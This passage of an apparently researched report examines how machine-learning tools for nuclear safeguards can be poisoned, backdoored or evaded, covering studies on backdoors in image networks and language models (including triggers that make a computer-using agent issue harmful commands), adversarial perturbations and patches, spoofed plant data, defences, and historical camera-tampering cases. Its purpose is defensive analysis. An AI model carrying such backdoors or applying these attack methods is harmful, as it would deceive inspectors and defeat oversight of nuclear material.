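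The study is weaker evidence that an attacker needs to corrupt only a little data. The training set had only about 182 truck recordings, so 48 flipped labels corrupted about 26% of them. Doubling the number of flips did not make the attack more successful, which suggests that the network's ability to recognize trucks was already fragile before the attack. The highest number of flips, 192, exceeds the number of truck recordings available for training, and Dahme does not explain the inconsistency. Dahme also tried a backdoor, but the network misclassified 94.9% of trucks with or without the trigger.

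Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has sponsored attacks on models built for nuclear plants. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes six attack scenarios that the laboratory gave to teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University. The models were meant for small reactors with few or no staff on site, where software would have to recognise events such as a coolant pump failure. The teams worked with simulated plants, and their attacks included label flipping and trojans, also called backdoors. Each team subverted a model, in some cases making it misidentify what was happening in the reactor.

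These were prototypes on testbeds, and the researchers had access that an outsider would first have to gain. They also concern reactor control, where a wrong answer may quickly become obvious because it disturbs the plant's operation, whereas a safeguards model that misses a cask movement causes no such disturbance. One of the six scenarios was closer to safeguards because it involved video surveillance of access to nuclear material, but the proposed attack would repurpose a trained model rather than poison its data.

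### Backdoors inside pretrained models

Most organisations download an image network that has already learned general features from a large collection, rather than training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own smaller set. Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data tends to overwrite a backdoor. In one earlier attack, the success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer instead of keeping some fixed.

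Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, found a way around this. They taught a network the backdoor together with the user's expected task, then suppressed the backdoor before releasing the network. In one test, the user reactivated the backdoor by fine-tuning the network on clean satellite images. The trigger had almost no effect before fine-tuning, but afterwards the network classified 87% of images with the trigger as parking lots, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 93%.

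The attacker needs to guess what the network will be used for. When the user's satellite images came from a different collection than the attacker's, the trigger still made one type of network classify 87% of other images as parking lots, and another type 49%. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the attack's success rate dropped from 45% to 0.04%. A backdoor for parking lots in a public network would probably have no effect in a cask store, but someone who knew that an inspectorate planned to fine-tune a particular network on pictures of casks could prepare a backdoor for casks.

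### Language models

Language models learn from text collected across the web, so an attacker may be able to poison them by publishing documents. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, which would make very large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attack with 100 documents did not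 work.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model and an easy one to notice. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters that learned to operate a computer. The backdoor made the model issue a harmful command when a prompt contained a trigger. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts when the trigger looked like part of an ordinary request, and on 10.5% when it was an artificial string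 of rare characters.

They also tried the artificial trigger with only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in the earlier study. In that single training run, the model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. A few hundred documents are therefore enough to plant a simple behaviour, but the evidence doesn't show that they can plant a complex one that lasts. However, success rose with model size in these experiments, and the models now in use are far larger.

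The IAEA runs a chatbot offline, but this can't undo poisoning done before the agency received the model. If a model that ranks open-source documents could learn to treat reports about one facility as unimportant, an adversary would gain more from poisoning it than from poisoning a model that helps with office work. Neither study tested an attack this subtle.

### Could someone poison a safeguards model?

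Adversaries could poison the European surveillance tool described earlier through its training footage from the inspected facility, the inspectors' labels or the general vision model it is built on, with each route suited to a different adversary.

The host state can influence the footage but not the labels. Repeating a harmless routine until the model ignores it would work much like the attack on a drifting baseline. The clean-label experiments apply less directly to a host because the researchers changed individual pixels. The camera signs its frames, so a host would have to produce the same effect with real objects and lighting. None of the experiments described here tested this.

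An insider at the inspectorate could flip labels directly. They might need to flip only a few, because a model for one camera is trained on far fewer pictures than a public dataset contains. The attack on truck recordings required flipping 48 labels, and label propagation might reduce that number further.

An outsider who poisons the general vision model must also get the trigger in front of the right camera, which a rival state could not easily do. A host state could do both if it had the skill to corrupt a public model and knew which one the inspectorate would choose. If the inspectorate keeps the general model fixed and trains only the small classifier on top, older attacks that fail under full retraining become a concern again.

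Triggers for satellite images would also be hard to reproduce on the ground. At the resolution of the UC Merced images, a 25 × 25 pixel square is 7.5 metres wide, about the size of a small roof, so a state could build one. But the square would have to appear in the same corner of the image as in training, and analysts choose how to crop their images. The faint pattern that Dräger and colleagues used covers the entire image, and nobody could realistically paint it on a landscape.

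Scarce images make these problems worse. In *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset*, Rutkowski, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States explain that images relevant to safeguards are rare because the technology is sensitive. Staging real scenes is costly, and expert labelling is slow and prone to error. They planned a set of one million real and computer-generated images of two types of uranium container. Such a set reduces dependence on the host's footage, but any poisoned images in it reach every model trained on the set. A small collection has the advantage that a person can look at every image.

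None of these experiments attacked a safeguards model in use, and none of the studies reports that anyone has poisoned one. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor doesn't show in a model's ordinary performance. Poisoning has happened outside safeguards, and Cinà and colleagues cite the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users.

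A host state that can stage a scene or cut the power to a camera may also see little reason to spend months corrupting a model. RAND, an American research organisation, examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI and judged them less dangerous than academic work implies, partly because cheaper methods that don't target the AI often work better.

### Defences and the attacks they faced

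The easiest defence is to recheck the labels. Someone who listened to 300 random training clips labelled as cars would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 48 mislabelled trucks, according to the sampling formula in the previous section. One wrong label does not prove sabotage, since honest labellers make mistakes, but a cluster of errors that all hide the same type of event would be suspicious.

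*Data filtering* automatically removes training examples that look unlike others with the same label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) presents a version that examines how the network responds internally to each example and doesn't need a trusted dataset for comparison. Attackers can respond to a filter by making smaller changes, though this weakens the attack somewhat. In safeguards, a genuine picture of a rare event also looks unusual, so a filter might discard the examples that inspectors most need the model to learn.

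*Trigger search* examines the finished model to find, for each class, the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that class. If a tiny patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. An attacker who expects such a search can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by adding correctly labelled training images that contain it. Other methods try to repair a model without identifying the trigger.

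The results in the table come from studies of satellite images. "Success" is the share of images containing the trigger that the model put in the class the attacker chose.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (trigger search) and activation clustering | White square, Brewer and colleagues | Not always effective |
| Eight defences, including both of the above | Square in all bands, Islam and colleagues | All had difficulty |
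| The same eight | Square in some bands, Islam and colleagues | None worked |
| Neural Cleanse | Hidden backdoor, Jin and colleagues | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE (trigger search) | Same hidden backdoor | Flagged no models |
| Fine-Pruning (removes inactive parts of the network) | Same hidden backdoor | Cut success from 87% to 20% and accuracy from 93% to 62%; more clean training restored accuracy to 92% and success to 48% |
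| MIMIC (retrains with the help of a reference model) | Same hidden backdoor | Cut success below 4%, but it returned to as much as 47% after clean fine-tuning |
| CLIP-Inspector (trigger search for one family of networks) | Same hidden backdoor in that family | Flagged all five models; repair cut success to 2% and left accuracy at 95% |

A defence can appear to work and then fail when the owner continues training. An inspectorate that retrains its models for each camera would need to repeat the search after every round of retraining. CLIP-Inspector shows that detection is possible, but it has succeeded only on one family of networks and against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Cinà and colleagues warn that researchers have seldom tested defences against attackers who know how the defences work.

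*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a language model to drop one known backdoor also removed others. A defender might therefore be able to remove an attacker's backdoor without finding its trigger, by planting another backdoor and training the model to drop it. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiments don't show whether this method would work against one built to resist removal.

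*Certified bounds* guarantee a model's resistance to poisoning rather than estimate it from tests. One approach is to split the training frames into 50 separate groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Suppose 40 vote that a cask is moving and 10 that it isn't. A false label can affect only the model whose group contains it, so 14 false labels could change at most 14 votes, leaving a majority of 26 to 24 that the cask is moving. With 15, the attacker could force a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker does with those 14 frames and however well they know the defence.

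The drawback is that each model sees only one-fiftieth of the data. With 500 labelled frames, each model would get 10, probably too few to learn anything useful. The guarantee also fails if label propagation copies one false label into several groups, or if all 50 models build on the same poisoned vision model. An alternative is to limit how far any one example can shift the weights during training. This reduces the influence of poisoned examples but does not guarantee the result, and only an inspectorate that trains the model itself can do it.

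## Experiments that feed false inputs to a trained model

Even a model trained on sound data is vulnerable to evasion, in which an attacker alters the input rather than the model. The attacker could edit an image file, change the scene in front of a camera or falsify instrument readings. Most experiments have used image files because they are the easiest to alter in a laboratory.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the answer

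An evasion attack uses nearly the same calculation as training, but to increase the model's error rather than reduce it. It keeps the weights fixed and works out whether to make each pixel brighter or darker. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) used this method to get past software that detects malicious PDF files.

An invented example shows why the changes can be so small. A frame has 100 × 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results with a constant, and reports a moving cask if the total is above zero. For one frame, the total is 4. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 1 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 1, a difference nobody would notice. Each change lowers the total by 0.001, so 10,000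 of them lower it by 10, to −6, and the model no longer reports the cask.

If the attacker had changed each pixel by one step in a random direction, the effects would mostly have cancelled out and the total would typically have moved by about 0.1. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail when a picture contains a much fainter deliberate change.

The attacker usually wants the change to be as small as possible. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and C the model's answer, the problem is to

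minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the example, the attacker could succeed by changing just over 4,000 of the 10,000 pixels by one step. Real networks are harder to search because C jumps abruptly from one answer to another. The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after its two inventors, gets around this by minimising

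‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′)

where f is a smooth function that falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets how much that counts against the size of the change. The software tries different values of c until it finds a small change that works.

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Short, La Pay and Gandhi, Sandia National Laboratories, 2019) compared three attacks on a model that sorted small pictures into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. An attack that changes the image in one step cut accuracy to 15.0%, and a version that takes several smaller steps cut it to 46.8%. The Carlini–Wagner attack cut it to 10.6%, about the same as guessing. The model classified one picture as a horse with 87% confidence. After an attack that left the picture looking almost the same, the model classified it as a bird with full confidence.

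Short and colleagues found no reliable defence against a wide range of attacks and advised against using machine learning where an adversary can tamper with the inputs. If it has to be used there, adding attacked images with correct labels to the training set makes attacks harder. An adversary can tamper with the inputs at every inspected facility, so an inspectorate can't avoid the problem, but it can limit how much depends on a model's answer.

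### The attack on images of uranium cylinders

Another Sandia team tried the Carlini–Wagner attack on pictures relevant to safeguards, using a model that recognised the curved cooling towers found at many power plants (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022, *Deep Deception*, slide presentation). A nearly invisible change to a picture of a tower made the model miss the tower. A similar change to another picture made it detect a tower that did not exist. An attacker could therefore use this method to hide a facility or raise a false alarm.

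A 2023 report by Farley and Katinas, also titled *Deep Deception*, describes an attack on images of the cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The images came from Limbo, a set of real and computer-generated images that Gastelum, Shead and Marshall present in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*. Farley and Katinas trained a highly accurate model and then altered a subset of the images. The model misclassified every altered image, although people could not see the changes. The attack also worked on images with more than one target object.

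Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure based on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine ripples. An ordinary photograph consists mostly of broad patterns, so a faint change spread over thousands of pixels can add fine ripples that stand out in the transform even though they are invisible in the picture.

An attacker who expects this check could add a penalty for fine ripples to the quantity the attack minimises. The altered image would probably differ more from the original, but it might pass the check. An inspectorate would need to test the check against such an attacker before relying on it.

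### What the attacker needs to know and control

The Carlini–Wagner attack is most effective when the attacker has the model and can calculate how it responds to every pixel. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND report on military AI mentioned earlier, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much access to the model matters. They attacked a simple classifier that sorted images into ten types of object and was 73% accurate on unaltered images. Attackers who lacked the model trained a substitute, altered images to fool it, and then used those images against the real model.

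| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model, including its weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker greatly reduced the model's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the images that this attacker used for training, accuracy after the attack rose only to 20%. They warn that the results may differ for other models, and theirs was small and not very accurate even before the attack. Still, an inspectorate should not rely on secrecy to protect a model, especially one built on a public vision network that a host state can also download.

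Two of the defences tested had drawbacks. One divided the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model was weaker because it had less data, and the attacker without any inside knowledge cut accuracy to between 10% and 12%. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

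The Limbo attack also requires altering an image after the camera has taken it, which signed frames would largely prevent. An attacker could still alter a frame after the inspectorate has checked its signature, but would need access to the inspectorate's computers. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder with such access could probably do far more damage in other ways than by adding faint patterns to images.

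Photographs from the web usually have no such protection, and whoever posts one can alter it first. A state that wants to hide a cylinder can choose not to publish the picture, so the attack may be more useful for causing false alarms. Someone could post many harmless photographs that a model would flag as showing nuclear equipment. An analyst could dismiss each one at a glance, but looking through them all would still take time.

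### Printed patches and camouflage

An attacker who cannot alter the image file can still change the scene by placing a printed pattern, called an *adversarial patch*, on or near an object. Design software tries the patch at different sizes, angles and brightness levels to find a pattern that fools the model under most of these conditions. Researchers have mainly tested patches on cars seen from above, which is closer to satellite monitoring than to camera surveillance in a cask hall.

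Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had some success in hiding real cars from a detector. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 × 0.8 m on car roofs, or laid strips 3.2 m long on the ground around the cars. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. The detector's average confidence score for the cars fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the case. The detector required a score of 0.5, so a car that had scored 0.9 would be missed after an 80% fall but still detected, at about 0.67, after a 25% fall.

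The conditions favoured the attacker, because Du and colleagues had complete knowledge of the detector and designed the patches using hundreds of pictures of the same street and car park. Some of the effect may have come from covering part of the car. When they added random patterns to digital pictures of the car park, the detector's confidence fell by 51%, more than it fell with the printed patches on two of the three cars there. They did not repeat the test with printed random patterns.

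The patch that works best in digital tests may not work best when printed and used outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that, in digital tests, strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86% and a patch on the roof reduced it by 73%. When the patches were printed, the roof patch reduced confidence more than the strips did. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, while a roof patch stays aligned with the car. Their figures for printed patches are the same as those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers are evidence from one field test.

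Hartnett and colleagues attached printed patches 1.2 m square to a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, laid others along its route, and recorded 22 videos from a drone, mostly at about 120 m. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although digital copies of the patches worked on pictures of the same desert. Close-up photographs of the printed patches also caused errors in the models, so the printing was probably not the main problem.

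The researchers suspected that the patches were too sensitive to scale. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture by about 10% removed the effect completely. One patch had been effective when it covered 160 × 160 pixels of a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, which would make it 48 m wide on the ground. The printed patch would cover only about four pixels in each direction in the same image.

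Zhang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same field test but draw a less negative conclusion. They report that the patches did cause errors at low altitude, such as the models detecting the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 30 m. In both accounts, the patches failed at greater heights. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft or satellite would require patches at least the size of football fields, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move.

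Newer work has made patches more practical to print. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could reproduce and used only those in the design. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead and a model that labels every pixel, one decal succeeded against 69% of vehicle images from 19–30 m and 4% from 50–63 m. The decals had little more effect than plain ones of the same size on models that draw boxes around vehicles.

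Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. All 21 attempts within the simulated range failed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13%. The success rate in simulation was 12%, and at that rate all 21 attempts would fail about 7% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

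A small experiment in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) had the opposite result. The researchers projected camouflage onto 3D-printed models 18 cm long, and it suppressed detection in every trial. This shows that such patterns can work on a solid object, but it is weak evidence that they would work on a painted vehicle in a yard, because a projector avoids some of the problems of printing, weather and wear.

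A cask hall lacks several of the obstacles that made these outdoor patches fail. The camera doesn't move, the lighting changes little, and the host state knows the distance to every cask. The state could set up its own camera nearby and test patterns for months. It would still need a good substitute for the inspectorate's model, and it would not find out whether the real one had missed anything. An inspector who visits the hall or looks at a few frames might also notice a bright pattern on a cask.

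A patch is also more likely to hide an entire event from a camera that records less often. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, a detector would still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. A surveillance camera that takes one picture every five minutes would record 12 frames of an hour-long transfer. If the patch's failures were independent, it would have an 89% chance of hiding the transfer in all 12 frames. None of the patch tests described here used an indoor safeguards camera, so they don't establish whether a patch could work in 99% of frames there.

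Satellite radar does not record colours, so fooling it requires other methods. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots, on top of military vehicles in radar images. A detector's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on images with reflectors. An unexplained bright spot may also prompt an analyst to order an ordinary photograph of the site. Zhang and colleagues recommend several defences, including comparing different types of sensor, because a pattern designed for a camera is unlikely to fool a radar.

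### Spoofed readings in a facility's operating data

Plant operators record flows, temperatures, weights and other data for their own purposes. Inspectors could learn a lot from this data at little extra cost, but they make limited use of it, partly because they can't easily tell whether the operator has altered it.

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* (2022), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Grimes, Otto and Wilson examined the case where inspectors authenticate only some of the instruments. They used example data from a nuclear facility to develop an algorithm that recognises activities of interest, then used machine learning to examine how hard it would be to hide those activities by spoofing the remaining instruments undetected.

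Suppose an operator secretly processes an extra batch overnight and replaces the flow and temperature readings with those of a quiet night. Inspectors have authenticated only the electricity meter. At those flow and temperature readings, the plant normally draws 20 kW, with a standard deviation of 2 kW. The pumps for the extra batch add 12 kW, so the meter shows 32 kW, six standard deviations above normal. A model that has learned how the readings usually vary together would flag the night as suspicious.

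Unlike the balance checks described earlier, which need a formula, this approach can use relationships that nobody has written down as equations, such as the link between pump power and temperature. The operator's best response would be physical, such as switching off 12 kW of other equipment during the batch so that the authenticated meter correctly reports 20 kW. Inspectors should therefore choose instruments whose readings the operator cannot easily offset. The operator could also poison the training data by running secret batches during the training period.

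Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents*, an article in a trade publication, describes an ordinary metals refinery where operators' displays showed normal operation despite failed sensors, wrongly set valves and pumps that were not running properly. Engineers found these faults by taking data directly from the sensors' signal wires and analysing it with machine learning. Nobody had tried to hide the faults, but an inspectorate that relied on the displays would also have missed them.

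### Detectors tested on simulated plants

Large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, currently need on-site laboratories to measure material precisely enough for safeguards. In *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020) investigated whether software could detect diversions using data from less precise instruments that run without an inspector. Their system first learns from past data to predict what should leave each stage of the process. It then calculates the residual, the measurement minus the prediction, which should be small and irregular when the plant is running normally.

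A second program, an isolation forest, checks for unusual residuals. It repeatedly divides the data at random points until each residual is alone. A residual far from the others is usually alone after a few divisions, which marks it as a possible anomaly. Finally, the system sets an alarm threshold for the whole plant. Tanks were hard to model because what leaves a tank depends on everything that has entered it, so the researchers gave the model a running average of the contents.

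On a simulated plant, the method could outperform traditional statistical tests, but only under certain conditions. It worked very well when systematic errors, such as a faulty calibration, were kept under control, and it could be more sensitive than the older tests to how the researchers represented measurement error. A diversion can look like a faulty calibration, so an operator who can influence calibrations might be able to weaken the detector, although the slides do not describe an attempt to do this. *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards* (2020), a poster on the wider programme, also notes that operators find such methods hard to interpret, which matters if inspectors have to justify an alarm to the state.

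The same team planned a detector for enrichment plants that analyzes how a large set of process signals varies together over different periods. One reason was that an existing monitor, which measures the enrichment of uranium gas flowing through a pipe, needs accurate temperature and pressure readings. The operator may supply those readings, and false ones could make a genuine measurement misleading.

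Shoman and colleagues tested for anomalies, not for an opponent who studies the detector and changes tactics. The antineutrino study described earlier, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*, is a partial exception because its simulated diverter learned from experience. But the diverter could choose only which fuel to take and what to replace it with. It could not falsify the detector's data, which a host state might also try.

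### Altered data on its way to a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a real plant and predicts what the instruments should show. Inspectors could use it to decide which parts of a large stream of remote data deserve attention. In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) of Idaho National Laboratory warn that someone could intercept and alter that stream, so that the twin's predictions no longer match what is happening in the plant. A state could do this to hide a diversion. Plachinda and Reyes offer a model that combines computers with physical equipment as a testbed for such threats.

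If a twin gets all its information from the stream it checks, it can miss false readings that agree with each other, like those of the linked meters described earlier. For example, it might fail to flag readings that are 5% too low for everything that enters and leaves a process. Inspectors could catch some of these false readings by giving the twin information from outside the stream, such as the plant's design or a weight they measured themselves.

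### Seismic signals and radiation spectra

Networks of seismometers help detect secret nuclear tests, and machine learning can help tell explosions from earthquakes. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested a model on real recordings from the Pacific Northwest of North America. The model correctly classified 84% of explosions and 87% of earthquakes. The paper also reported signs that up to 5% of the earthquake labels in its catalogue might be wrong, which makes both training and testing less reliable.

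Even without an attacker, the model misclassified about one explosion in six in this test. A state planning a secret nuclear test might therefore gain more from studying which explosions such models already confuse with other events than from crafting a false signal. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how seismic detectors behave when channels are missing or noise increases. A host state could cause either problem at a station on its territory and blame the equipment.

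Published evasion tests are hard to find for seismic models and for models that identify radioactive materials from gamma rays. The image experiments are a poor guide to gamma-ray models because an attacker can set each pixel separately but has much less control over a physical radiation source. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies, and shielding weakens many of them at once. An attacker who does not alter the detector's data can only combine real sources and shielding, which leaves far fewer possible changes to search through. Inspectors could generate many of these combinations and use them to test a model before relying on it.

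## Recorded cases of tampered, suspect and missing monitoring data

Few cases of tampered, suspect or missing monitoring data are on the public record. Most involve cameras that broke down, went dark or disappeared, and in several cases the parties still disagree about the cause.

### Failing cameras at a Pakistani reactor

Canada supplied both the KANUPP power reactor near Karachi and its fuel. Spector (1984) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Today* that this made the fuel easy to check. Inspectors knew how much had arrived, so the fresh fuel, the fuel in the reactor and the spent fuel had to add up to that amount. In September 1980, Pakistan announced that it had completed its own fuel plant, which it did not let the IAEA monitor, so inspectors no longer knew the total. Pakistan could in principle have put undeclared fuel into the reactor and removed it once it contained plutonium, leaving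 the declared fuel untouched.

Operators can change this reactor's fuel while it is running, so inspectors could not rely on shutdowns to know when to look, and the cameras became more important. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax* describes them as adapted 8 mm film cameras in sealed boxes, mounted in pairs, one wide-angle and one telephoto. They photographed the spent-fuel pond and a decontamination bay every eight to ten minutes. Inspectors developed the film in a darkroom at the site, and Pakistan did not allow it to leave the country.

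In autumn 1981, American officials told the New York Times that inspectors had found irregularities at the plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *US thinks Pakistan using A-power fuel for weapons* (1981) repeats the officials' two reasons for suspicion, which were unusually frequent failures of surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. The CIA's *Warning Report* (1981), a secret memorandum from August, cites a preliminary analysis indicating that a large amount of irradiated fuel, possibly containing enough plutonium for a bomb, "could have been diverted" in recent months. The analysis concerned diversion that the monitoring could not rule out, and nobody had seen any fuel leave the plant.

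Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, told its board that the agency could no longer certify that nobody had diverted fuel from the reactor. According to Spector, this was the agency's first such finding. Sources disagree about whether he told the board in September or October.

No public evidence shows that anyone tampered with the cameras. They stood on a hot, humid coast, and Pakistan agreed to let the IAEA treat them with silica gel, a drying agent, to stop them from breaking down. This suggests that the climate caused at least some of the failures. The head of Pakistan's nuclear programme denied that the reactor was making plutonium for weapons, but Pakistan resisted measures that could have settled the matter, including extra cameras and automatic counters to record each movement of fuel. *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits* (Ruby, 1981) reports that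 Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador to the IAEA, told senators the agency would be able to detect a diversion in Pakistan only if it installed new cameras and inspectors visited more often.

Pakistan accepted most of the new equipment in November 1982, and the IAEA considered its safeguards at the reactor adequate again from March 1983. Spector doubts that Pakistan diverted much in the meantime. The reactor ran only intermittently until September 1982, the fuel plant had made very little fuel, and the existing safeguards would have blocked some diversion routes. Spector concludes that any secret production was probably no more than a fraction of the reactor's normal yearly output. But a normal year's output contained 24 kg of plutonium, so a third of it would have been the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. It is more reassuring that Pakistan would also have needed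 a plant to extract the plutonium, and that the laboratory it had built for this still appeared inactive in mid-1984.

### Sandbags and darkened rooms in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. UNSCOM used cameras and air samplers to monitor dual-use equipment, which can serve civilian industry or weapons production. On 29 October 1997, Iraq announced that it would no longer admit American inspectors. UNSCOM refused to send its teams without them, so inspections stopped while the cameras kept running.

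A week later, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, complained to the Security Council. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment* quotes his charge that Iraq had moved "significant pieces of dual-capable equipment" out of the cameras' view. He also reported tampering with the cameras. In UNSCOM's *Letter dated 5 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997), Butler concluded that inspectors could not rule out that the monitored facilities had been making weapons.

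Iraq replied the next day. Hasan (1997), in *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, passed on a statement by Iraq's foreign minister, who admitted that Iraq had moved equipment but said this was to protect it from an expected American attack. The minister denied that anyone had tampered with a camera and said that one had been damaged when a rocket engine exploded during a test of a permitted missile.

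Butler and his deputy, Charles Duelfer, gave more detail at a briefing summarised in the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997). Someone had switched off the lights at some sites, which left the video screens dark. When the lights came back on, Duelfer said, "there was nothing there". Another camera that had shown relevant equipment the day before now showed sandbags, and inspectors could not tell whether the equipment was behind them. Iraq had also prevented a team from changing the cassette in an air sampler, which kept it from working. Butler said some monitored sites could have switched to chemical weapons work within days.

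None of this required technical skill or produced a false picture. Even perfect data authentication would only have confirmed that the pictures of sandbags were genuine. The current IAEA surveillance camera can run on batteries for long periods without external power, but it can't light the room.

On 12 November, the UN Security Council sided with Butler and listed tampering with cameras among Iraq's violations. Inspections resumed on 22 November, nearly three weeks after Iraq first blocked them. UNSCOM asked where the equipment had been, and Iraq answered that this information was unnecessary, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998).

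Inspectors then tried to work out what Iraq had done during the gap. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) reports that the equipment was back in place at every facility they had visited. They had found no misuse, apart from one possible case at a chemical facility that they were still investigating. In January 1998, Butler confirmed that UNSCOM had found no direct evidence of prohibited use. This finding is weaker than continuity of knowledge, because returned equipment may show little sign of how it was used elsewhere.

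Duelfer later led the American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, and its investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Obstruction is therefore good evidence that a state wants to stop the monitoring, but it does not reliably show what the state is hiding.

### Recorded readings at an enrichment plant

In the best-established case of falsified readings at a nuclear facility, the host state was the victim. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Analysts who examined the code found that it could record the plant's normal readings and replay them to the operators while it interfered with the centrifuges. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

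Stuxnet fed false readings to the plant's own control room, which is easier than falsifying readings from a sealed IAEA instrument that signs its data. But inspectors who use an operator's process data to save money would also receive any false readings it contains, even if the operator is honest. Researchers found Stuxnet because it had spread to computers outside the plant, not because of the replayed readings.

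### Silent test-ban stations in Russia

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that monitors sound and air for signs of secret nuclear tests. Its radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and each host country operates the stations on its territory. Russia has six radionuclide stations according to *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (RFE/RL, 2019) and seven according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

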